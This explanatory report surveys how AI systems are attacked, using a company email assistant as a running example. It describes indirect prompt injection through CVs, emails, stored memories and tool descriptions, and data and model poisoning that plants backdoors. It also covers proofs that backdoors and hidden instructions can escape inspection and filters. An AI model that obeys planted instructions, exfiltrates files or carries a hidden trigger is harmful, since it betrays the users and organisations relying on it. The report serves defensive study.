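# AI systems as an attack surface: how adversaries influence outputs and corrupt data, and what governance and controls do about it

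## What an attack surface is and what AI adds to it

The attack surface of a computer system is every point where an adversary can put something into the system, take something out of it or change it. The *attack surface* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary has nearly the same wording and places those points on the boundary of a system, one of its components or its environment. For an ordinary web service, they include the login page, open network ports, files that customers upload, the service's code libraries and employees who hold passwords. Security teams try to keep these points few and guard those that remain.

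An AI system has all of those points, since it runs on ordinary computers and networks, and some that other software lacks. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can alter the examples can alter the behaviour. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, receives instructions in plain language, in the same stream as the material it is supposed to work on. A sentence in an email can therefore act on the system much as a command would. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and it predates today's chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first attacks on training data to 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters.

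Organisations defend themselves with technical and governance controls. A technical control is a mechanism in the system that prevents, limits or detects an attack, such as a filter or a permission check. A governance control is a rule, role or procedure that decides which AI the organisation uses, what data and access it gets, and who is accountable for it. Shadow AI, meaning AI tools used within an organisation without its approval or knowledge, tends to escape both, because the organisation can't set permissions on a tool it doesn't know about. People in the field disagree about how much of the present exposure comes from weak controls and how much from the models themselves. The distinction matters because a company can tighten its permissions quickly but usually can't rebuild the language model it depends on.

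### What the adversary wants, knows and can change

A point on the attack surface is a danger only if somebody can reach it and has a reason to. Analysts therefore start from a threat model, a statement of what the adversary wants, knows and can change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three universities and elsewhere, gives a typical threat model for agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can act as well as answer. The adversary controls or influences some of the web pages, documents, code or tool outputs that the agent comes across, and wants to misuse the agent's access, for instance to steal a sensitive file. The adversary cannot see inside the model and has not broken into the software that enforces the rules.

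A finding may no longer apply if one part of the threat model changes. A company that knows a defence works against strangers who send email still knows little about whether it works against a supplier who ships a tampered model. An attack that needs a full copy of the model may or may not work when the adversary can only query the model.

Adversaries try to defeat one or more of the three long-standing goals of computer security. Confidentiality means that information stays with the people entitled to it, integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owners intend, and availability means that the system works when people need it. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives examples for agents: leaked passwords and access keys breach confidentiality, tampered tool outputs and unauthorised changes to a code repository breach integrity, and a flood of tool calls that disrupts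 a service breaches availability.

This report focuses mainly on integrity, because influencing a system's outputs and corrupting its data both violate it. These violations often compromise confidentiality too. For example, an assistant that sends a contract to a stranger has leaked a secret, often because someone got it to follow the wrong instructions.

### One assistant and the ways into it

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming email, searches internal documents, keeps notes on each user across sessions, and sends messages. To answer a question about a supplier's terms, the assistant fetches the relevant documents and then writes its answer from them, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The company downloaded the underlying model from a public repository and fine-tuned it, meaning it trained the model a little further, on old correspondence.

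An outsider can influence this assistant through its training data, before the model is built. Developers collect much of a language model's training text from the open web, and some publishers of training sets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages. Vassilev and colleagues note that an adversary may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and put new content there. This is data poisoning, which means placing or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the adversary wants. The adversary may want a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present. The company also fine-tunes the model on its old correspondence, which includes plenty of text that outsiders wrote, so they could poison that data too.

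A downloaded model is a separate entry point. Whoever built or altered the file controls the model directly, so the adversary does not need to tamper with the training data. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) cites a demonstration in which a maliciously trained model passed standard validation and still responded to inputs chosen by the adversary. The company cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove such behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues point to experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

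Once the assistant is running, text is the easiest way to attack it. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an adversary's instructions. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it is in content the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates the indirect kind with a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may treat that line as an instruction. Any outside document in the company's searchable store, such as a quotation or a CV, can contain such a line, which stays there until somebody asks a question that retrieves it.

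Email is even more exposed, since anyone who knows an address can write to it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns of phishing emails whose hidden instructions make an email-monitoring agent download malicious software. Vassilev and colleagues add that the planted text might tell the assistant to forward certain messages to the adversary, or to send the same text to everyone in the user's contact list, in which case it would spread like a worm.

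Stored memory lets an attack take effect long after the adversary plants it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app that let instructions in an untrusted document or website enter the app's saved memories. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the adversary's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text, even if the user had long since closed the document or website. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, stresses that such attacks are hard to detect because an adversary can plant something weeks before it takes effect, and neither event need look abnormal.

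Tool descriptions are a less obvious part of the attack surface. The assistant chooses tools partly by their short descriptions, many of which are written by outside parties. If the company connects a calendar service through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools, the service's description becomes part of the model's input. Chu describes malicious tool servers that get an agent to hand over data by hiding instructions in such descriptions. A description can also mislead without hidden instructions. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

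Prompts are an entry point for anyone who can type them. Only employees should be able to prompt an internal assistant, so an outsider needs a stolen login or an accomplice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which a malicious insider who is not on the IT team asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it and it never checks who is asking.

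The last way in is through the accounts the assistant uses. It needs credentials to open the mailbox, read the document store and send messages, and an adversary who steals them can bypass the model. Organisations make the theft easier when they never change the keys or share one key among several agents. Giving an assistant too much access creates a separate risk. The same guidance mentions an email assistant with write access to any inbox, which breaks the rule of least privilege, that a program or agent should have only the access its present task needs. It also describes a purchasing agent with broad rights over finance, email and contracts. An adversary compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's rights, and approves payments while the logs show a trusted agent at work. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program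 with more authority than they have into using that authority on their behalf.

An attack on the assistant would probably pass through several of these points. For example, a stranger's email arrives, the search tool fetches a confidential file, and the company's own mail account sends the file out.

### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which the attack happens (training or deployment), and the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Predictive AI sorts or estimates, as a spam filter does. Generative AI, such as the company's assistant, produces text, images or other content.

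For the adversary's goals, the taxonomy uses integrity and availability in their usual senses but replaces confidentiality with "privacy". According to the taxonomy, researchers in this field have tended to use that word both for the exposure of personal records in the training data and for the theft of the model itself, which does not involve personal privacy. Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the adversary gets around the restrictions that an owner has put on the system. This is usually called a jailbreak, as when a user persuades a chatbot to give forbidden advice.

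Capability means what the adversary can control. For generative AI, the taxonomy lists control over training data, control over the model's parameters, the ability to query the system, and "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model takes in while running. Resource control makes indirect prompt injection possible, and it takes little effort, since writing to the company's public email address is enough.

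Attacks range from white-box, where the adversary knows the training data and the model's internal structure, to black-box, where the adversary knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send inputs and look at the results. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box tests show how a system fares against the worst case, though they may look unrealistic. They also include adaptive attacks, which an adversary designs with knowledge of the defence and revises after each failure.

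The main attacks then fall out as follows.

| Attack | Type of AI and stage | What the adversary needs | Goals it can serve | Against the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Predictive, deployment | Control over an input, or the ability to query | Integrity | A message reworded to slip past the spam filter in front of the assistant |
| Data poisoning | Both, training | Control over part of the training data | Integrity and availability; in generative AI also privacy and misuse | Planted web pages, or outsiders' text in the old correspondence |
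| Model poisoning | Both, training or supply | Control over the model's parameters | Integrity and availability | A tampered model in the public repository |
| Privacy attacks | Both, deployment | The ability to query | Privacy | Questions that draw old correspondence out of the fine-tuned model |
| Direct prompt injection | Generative, deployment | The ability to query | All four | Instructions typed by somebody with a login |
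| Indirect prompt injection | Generative, deployment | Control over a resource the model reads | Integrity, availability and privacy | Instructions in an email or a retrieved document |

Evasion depends on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets them wrong. The best-known cases come from computer vision, where models have mistaken altered stop signs for speed-limit signs. Backdoor attacks span both stages, because the adversary has to plant the behaviour during training and then present the trigger to the finished model. The taxonomy has no separate row for poisoned memories or misleading tool descriptions, but both fit reasonably well under indirect prompt injection because a third party supplies text that the model later takes in.

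Stolen credentials and excessive permissions fall outside this taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems also face attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks, including attacks on the platforms that host them, and leave those to older taxonomies. That limit is reasonable for a work on adversarial machine learning, but someone who learned about AI security only from this taxonomy would know many ways to manipulate a model and very little about credentials or permissions.

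Chu objects to sorting attacks by type. A mathematical distortion of a model's input and a poisoned document in a memory store both count as "adversarial inputs", but the first calls for a repair to the model and the second for better memory management. Chu instead divides an agent into seven layers and assigns 116 papers to them: the foundation model, planning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, the surrounding ecosystem of suppliers and, at the top, governance. The scheme helps a designer decide where a control belongs. Its counts deserve some caution because one person classified all the papers and nobody independently checked the results.

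### A new surface or old failures

On one view, AI is a new attack surface because data and language now steer what a system does. David C supports this view by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in which a database ran text from a web form as a command. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by forcing the database to keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation to enforce, so prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

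Others reach a similar position about agents. Chu argues that an agent's attack surface differs in kind from a chatbot's, partly because a series of actions can cause harm even if the agent had permission to take each one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists memory poisoning and tool compromise among the attack routes specific to agents, and finds that no standard yet exists for reporting security incidents that involve them. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, also described new risks from agents' autonomy and interconnectedness when it announced the joint guidance on them. If all this is right, the company could patch every server and still lose a file because its AI system followed instructions in an email.

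The opposing view holds that most AI breaches are ordinary failures of access, configuration and suppliers. "The model is rarely the weak point," writes RK (2026) in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, published in VentureBeat. Developers give an agent broad access because that is the quickest way to get a demonstration working, and the agent keeps that access when it goes into real use. RK argues that a more capable and better-behaved model would not fix these problems. RK also attributes them to governance, since companies hand AI security to data-science teams, and the security engineers who know how to limit credentials often hear of an agent only after it is live. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, looks at recent intrusions and finds mostly accounts with too much access, needlessly exposed internal systems and everyday configuration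 mistakes. In Lorica's reading, attackers had become more persistent because they now use AI and can keep trying after thousands of failures.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the most detailed case, mapping eleven real attacks on AI products onto long-established security principles. In all eleven, information flowed somewhere it should not have, and at least six attacks violated the principle of least privilege. The paper proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules outside it, as an operating system does with any program. Yet it does so for a reason David C could have given. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It also concedes that the old principles are hard to apply to agents, because an agent's job changes with every request. A phone app has a fixed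 job, so its maker can list the permissions it needs.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest, and some authors belong to both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that every component of an agent "widens the attack surface", and a page later that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems" which belong under existing security frameworks. The camps disagree partly about what to call the cause of a failure. If an assistant obeys a stranger's email and sends out a confidential file, one analyst will blame the model for obeying, and another will blame the company for letting an assistant that reads strangers' email send files to strangers. Correcting either problem would have prevented the loss.

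There is still disagreement about where the exposure mainly lies, and the two views make different predictions. If it lies mainly in the models, determined adversaries should keep succeeding against systems with carefully set access and permissions, at least where the assistant has to both read outside text and act. If it lies mainly in ordinary failures, organisations that limit access should suffer few serious losses even while their models remain easy to fool.

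Each side also relies on a different kind of evidence. Prompt injection experiments include an adversary by design, but the incidents in real-world collections often don't involve one. Of the 72 agent incidents with real-world harm collected in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 62 involved no attacker. In those cases, the agent did its assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test suite that ran on the same database as the live site.

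## Theory: can a model be made to tell instructions from data?

If a language model could reliably tell its owner's instructions from text that a stranger wrote, most prompt injection would stop working. Computer scientists have tried to prove this possible or impossible. Their work builds on the simpler problem of how far an adversary can move a classifier's answer by making small changes to the input.

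### Small changes and a guarantee against them

Take an image classifier f, an image x (a list of pixel values) and its correct label y. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the answer is, as small as possible. An adversary looking for an adversarial example leaves the weights alone and looks for a change d that makes the loss as large as possible:

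maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e

The limit e keeps the change small enough that a person wouldn't notice it.

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and the weights have an average size of 1, some positive and some negative. The adversary raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change raises the score, for a total of 0.01 × 1,000 × 1 = 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.3 if every weight had a size of exactly 1. The adversary's effect is large because many small changes add up, yet no single input looks wrong. Deep networks aren't linear, but they often behave roughly as if they were when the input changes only slightly.

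Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against such changes. The defender classifies many copies of the image, each with random noise of standard deviation s added to every input, and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability of that answer under the noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no change with a length (in the ordinary Euclidean sense) below R can alter the result, however clever the adversary is:

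R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The length of the adversary's change in the linear example is 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32, so this guarantee would cover it.

The company's email assistant has no comparable protection. The guarantee only covers changes up to a limited size, and a stranger who writes an email chooses every word of it. The distance between two texts also doesn't track their difference in meaning. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence, while a complete paraphrase can leave its meaning intact. A defender might certify that swapping any three words won't change the assistant's answer, but the stranger can change more than three. An unchanging answer is also the wrong goal, because the assistant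 should respond differently to different emails. It has to use what a message contains while ignoring any orders in it, and smoothing can't express that distinction.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

In SQL, the language of database commands, programmers keep commands and data apart with parameterised queries. The programmer sends the database a command with blanks in it, and the database works out the command's structure before the text from the web form goes into the blanks, so it can't treat that text as part of a command. As *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, this solution didn't depend on getting better at recognising malicious queries.

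Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, argues that parameterised queries make his systems 100% safe from SQL injection. If he forgets to use one and somebody reports it, he fixes the mistake and is fully protected again. He thinks that nothing people do online with SQL databases would be safe if the defence worked only 99% of the time.

A prompt has no separate slot for data. The developer's instructions and a stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts what comes next. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre contrasts this with SQL, where the database engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in a query. Inside a language model, there is only the next token. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to give it less authority. In David C's view,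 such methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. They make the assistant less likely to obey an email but don't rule it out.

Instructions are harder to tell from data in natural language because the same sentence can be either. "Please send the signed contract by Friday" is an instruction if an employee types it to the assistant, but in a supplier's email it is information about what the supplier wants. SQL's grammar lets a database separate the two, but English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

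David C argues from how the models work that prompt injection may never have a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. This is not a proof, and he claims only "a good chance" that it is true. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, because an adversary can reword an attack endlessly. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks did not peak until around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults spread only after years of data leaks. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

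Google takes much the same position about its own products. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google keeps collecting new attacks, generates variations on them, and retrains its models and filters to resist them. Gavish reports that the training has made attacks succeed less often but gives no figure.

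### Proofs about the shared stream

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this argument into a theorem. A model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and it uses the same list whoever wrote the token. The word "you" starts out identical in the developer's instructions and in a stranger's email. Now suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the lowest error rate anyone can achieve is

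P = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical representations and 1 when their representations never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even the best guesser is wrong 1% of the time. The error falls to zero only if there is no overlap at all.

The overlap is obvious for single tokens, but a model doesn't decide what to do from single tokens. In its later layers, each token's representation depends on the text before it, including any markers, so it could in principle differ according to where the token came from. Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap persists in these representations, which matter most, but they don't derive it. The assumption is plausible, since researchers have found meaningless strings of characters that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

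Attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens, mixes the untrusted email into the same computation that selects a tool or refuses a request. Training can cover only a finite number of the endless ways an adversary can encode a message. Pant and colleagues therefore conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions about tools, refusals and memory depend only on what the untrusted text means, and not on how it is encoded.

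They also call perfect prevention "mathematically impossible", which is a stronger claim than this reasoning supports. No one can certify from finite training that a model handles every encoding correctly, but a model might still do so. The property they study is also only part of what the company needs, because an assistant that obeyed every order in every email, in any encoding, would satisfy it.

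*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) examines a different defence, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. The paper proves that no wrapper can simultaneously give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe. If prompts have risk scores and vary gradually from safe to dangerous, the wrapper leaves every prompt below the danger threshold unchanged. Because similar prompts must get similar rewrites, it also leaves the prompt at the threshold unchanged and can make only small changes to those just beyond it. Where risk rises faster than those changes can reduce it, some dangerous prompts get through.

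The theorem doesn't apply to changes in the model itself or to systems that can reject a prompt, as an ordinary filter does. It also treats prompts as points in a continuous space. Real text is made of discrete words, so the problematic point on the threshold may not match anything a person could type.

### Filters that block

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on filters that reject prompts. It considers a small, fast filter in front of a larger model that nobody fully trusts, much as the company might scan each email with a small classifier before the assistant reads it. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but can't be solved without a set amount of computation. The adversary seals an instruction inside the puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt.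 The large model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't detect that the puzzle is there.

Ball and colleagues prove that if such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of generating harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. They also prove versions that don't require the filter to be faster than the model. If the adversary shares a secret key with the model, or uses the model's public key, no filter that runs in polynomial time (time that grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem) can detect the harmful prompts. These versions need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but the model has to cooperate with the adversary.

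Checking the model's answers instead of its prompts doesn't solve the problem. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct another of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some measure but indistinguishable from the original's, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. This matters where harm is hard to judge, as in their example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They find related barriers for filters that rewrite prompts, at least if sufficiently robust watermarks for AI text exist.

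Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived. It solves puzzles hidden in its prompts and follows the instructions it finds, and no honest developer would set out to build such a model. But they point out that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. This precedent is a reason to take the theorem seriously, though it doesn't suggest that the company's inbox is full of undetectable instructions. The practical lesson is that a filter much weaker than the model it protects may miss messages that the model can understand.

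Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, ask whether any filter, fast or slow, can block text according to its meaning. They start from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that no general procedure can read a program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. So no filter can always tell whether a program that a model receives or writes is malicious. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they point to malware detection as evidence that the problem stays hard in practice.

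Their other result does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a user asks a model to scramble its answer using a reversible rule that the user knows. A forbidden answer should still count as forbidden after scrambling, because the user can unscramble it. But any harmless-looking text could be a forbidden one under some scrambling rule. A filter without access to the user's rule must therefore block everything or allow everything.

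The proof assumes that the model can carry out the scrambling correctly. In 2023 models often made mistakes on such tasks, though Glukhov and colleagues noted that a model connected to a code interpreter might not. Agents now commonly run code, so the assumption is easier to satisfy. An adversary can also avoid scrambling by asking for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembling them afterwards, so that no single conversation contains forbidden content for a filter to detect.

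The company would have the same problem with its outgoing mail. A scanner that looks for confidential text could miss a contract if the assistant had followed hidden instructions to encode it first. Approving only messages from a fixed list would work, but an assistant limited to stock replies would be much less useful.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The company also downloaded its model from a source it doesn't know, and wants to know whether the file contains a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no efficient inspection can determine this. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's tests, but the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few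 minor digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

One version uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm adds a signature check to the model so that the model changes its decision whenever the minor digits contain a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model and doesn't have the key can't feasibly find any input on which it differs from the clean model. This version works for any classifier, but its guarantee doesn't cover inspectors who can look inside the model.

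The company has the model file, so it can look inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger construction for this case, proven for two simple kinds of model: one that learns from random Fourier features (randomly chosen waves computed from the input) and a neural network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Even an inspector with the weights, the training data and those random numbers can't efficiently tell the result from an honest model. The proofs assume that it is hard to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and to find a hidden cluster in a random graph.

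This result also undermines efforts to certify that a model has no adversarial examples. If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, and someone found an undetectable backdoor for that method, a second classifier would look just as robust even though every input had an adversarial example. But the stronger construction doesn't cover large language models, and it assumes the adversary controls training.

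An adversary who can only mislabel training data may have much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model solely through the labels on poisoned examples. To plant such a backdoor, the training procedure has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the adversary used can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

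Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret behind the trigger was a single position in the input, the adversary's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When recovering the secret required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

But the defender needs examples of the trigger at work, and a company that suspects nothing has none. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a rule from noticing that a backdoor exists. The theorem also doesn't cover adversaries who tailor the training inputs to the secret rule or edit the weights directly. This suggests that the model's supplier could hide far more from the company than an outsider who slips a few mislabelled examples into its training data.

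A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a form of randomised smoothing, in which the defender masks the adjustment that activates the backdoor by adding slightly larger noise to each input. The defender has to know roughly how large that adjustment is. An adversary who learns how much noise to expect can defeat the defence with a larger adjustment, and adding enough noise to mask that might make the model useless on honest inputs.

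Further training is less dependable because the signature backdoor can survive it, as Goldwasser and colleagues show. A customer could instead demand a proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm with properly chosen random numbers. This works best when the supplier provides only computing power, but such proofs still take considerably more work than the training itself.

### The cryptographic assumptions in 2026

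The results on filters and undetectable backdoors hold only if certain mathematical problems are hard, and in 2026 AI systems weakened some of the cryptography that depends on such problems. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

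In November, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, assessed a more far-reaching result. Anthropic had found a much faster quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. It reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack on either kind by an ordinary computer. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't say which cryptography was affected, but they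 said that NIST's new post-quantum standards were not.

The theorems appear to hold so far. The signature backdoor can use any secure signature scheme, so the weakening of HAWK doesn't affect it as long as other schemes remain secure. The backdoor for random Fourier features relies on general lattice problems being hard, while the new attacks exploit the extra structure of special ones. A polynomial-time attack would break these proofs, but an attack that takes slightly less than exponential time is still far from that.

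The time-lock puzzle is harder to judge. The best-known design relies on repeatedly squaring a number modulo the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor that product can skip most of the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed whether their findings make factoring easier. Even if they do, the theorem could still apply, because it requires only that some time-lock puzzle exists.

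Defenders would gain little if the assumption turned out to be false. The proof that certain filters can't exist would no longer hold, but defenders would still have to find such a filter. And if digital signatures became unreliable, the company would lose a standard way to check that a downloaded model came from its maker.

### From worst cases to working systems

A proof that some attack exists doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. Ball and colleagues prove that certain models defeat certain filters, but those filters could still stop nearly everything real adversaries send. The theorem by Pant and colleagues would also hold for a model that failed once in a million emails. Success rates have to be measured, including through the red-teaming contests covered in a later section.

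But a low success rate protects a company only if adversaries give up. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, an adversary has a 63% chance of at least one success with 100 emails and a 95% chance with 300. Real attempts aren't independent, so near-identical emails may all fail for the same reason, while an adversary who learns from each failure can do better than these figures. This is why Willison doesn't consider stopping 99% of attacks good enough. David C notes, however, that failed tool calls can reveal an attack while the adversary is still refining it.

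More importantly, a limit on the model isn't necessarily a limit on the system around it. The theorists seem to contradict each other here. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* concludes that instructions have to be separated from data outside the model, because they can't be separated inside it. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe.

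Both can be right, because they concern different kinds of outside control. The filters that Ball and colleagues study check whether a prompt is harmful, while a permission check determines whether the assistant may take an action, such as sending files to a particular address. The permission check doesn't depend on interpreting the email, so the adversary gains nothing by hiding an instruction in a puzzle or a code. Pant and colleagues likewise exempt systems in which a separate program authorises tool calls, along with models built to keep trusted and untrusted text apart internally. Glukhov and colleagues, who gave up on filtering by meaning, also recommend access controls.

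David C passes on a simple version of this idea from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to make the company's mail account send a contract, so the assistant shouldn't be able to send one while reading the stranger's email. The rule would stop the attack in the previous section even if the model were completely fooled. It would also prevent much of the work the company wanted the assistant to do, such as reading a supplier's question, finding the right contract and replying. Later tests show how much less useful such designs make an assistant.

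*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies another limit of separation, which is that hostile data can do harm even when the model follows no hostile instruction. Suppose a fraudster sends a company an invoice containing the fraudster's account number, and an employee asks the assistant to pay it. The assistant does what the employee asked and copies the number into the payment tool. A rule that payments may go only to accounts already on record would stop the payment, but somebody at the company has to write that rule and keep the records correct.

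## Experiments that corrupt training data

The false invoice in the previous section misleads an assistant that is already running. An adversary can also act months earlier, by corrupting the data that developers use to train the model. The adversary has to get text or images into a dataset that somebody will use and past the developer's filters. The planted items then have to teach the model either a backdoor, which links a trigger to a behaviour, or a false claim that it will repeat to anyone who asks. What the model learns also has to survive later training, since developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining uses a huge amount of general text, mostly from the web. Post-training then uses much smaller sets of example conversations and human ratings to turn the result into a usable assistant.

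Few experiments follow an attack through all these steps. Most assume the planted items are already in the dataset and measure what the model learns from them.

### Getting into the data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider with little money could corrupt web-scale training data.

One experiment tested the domain-buying attack from the first section. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who buys an expired domain can change the images at its addresses. Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar dataset, for $60. They bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and returned only error messages to visitors. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

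The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, but can choose to replace images whose captions suit the attack. To test this, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a chosen image. Another 1,000-image attack got a safety filter to flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

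The other way is to time edits to Wikipedia's snapshots. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a bad edit that is live when the article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. The English Wikipedia's snapshot process went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They combined this with records of how long past vandalism had lasted and estimated that well-timed edits could poison 6.5% of English articles. The figure for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they concede that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real adversary well below these numbers.

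They also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack on two of the datasets, and found none. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

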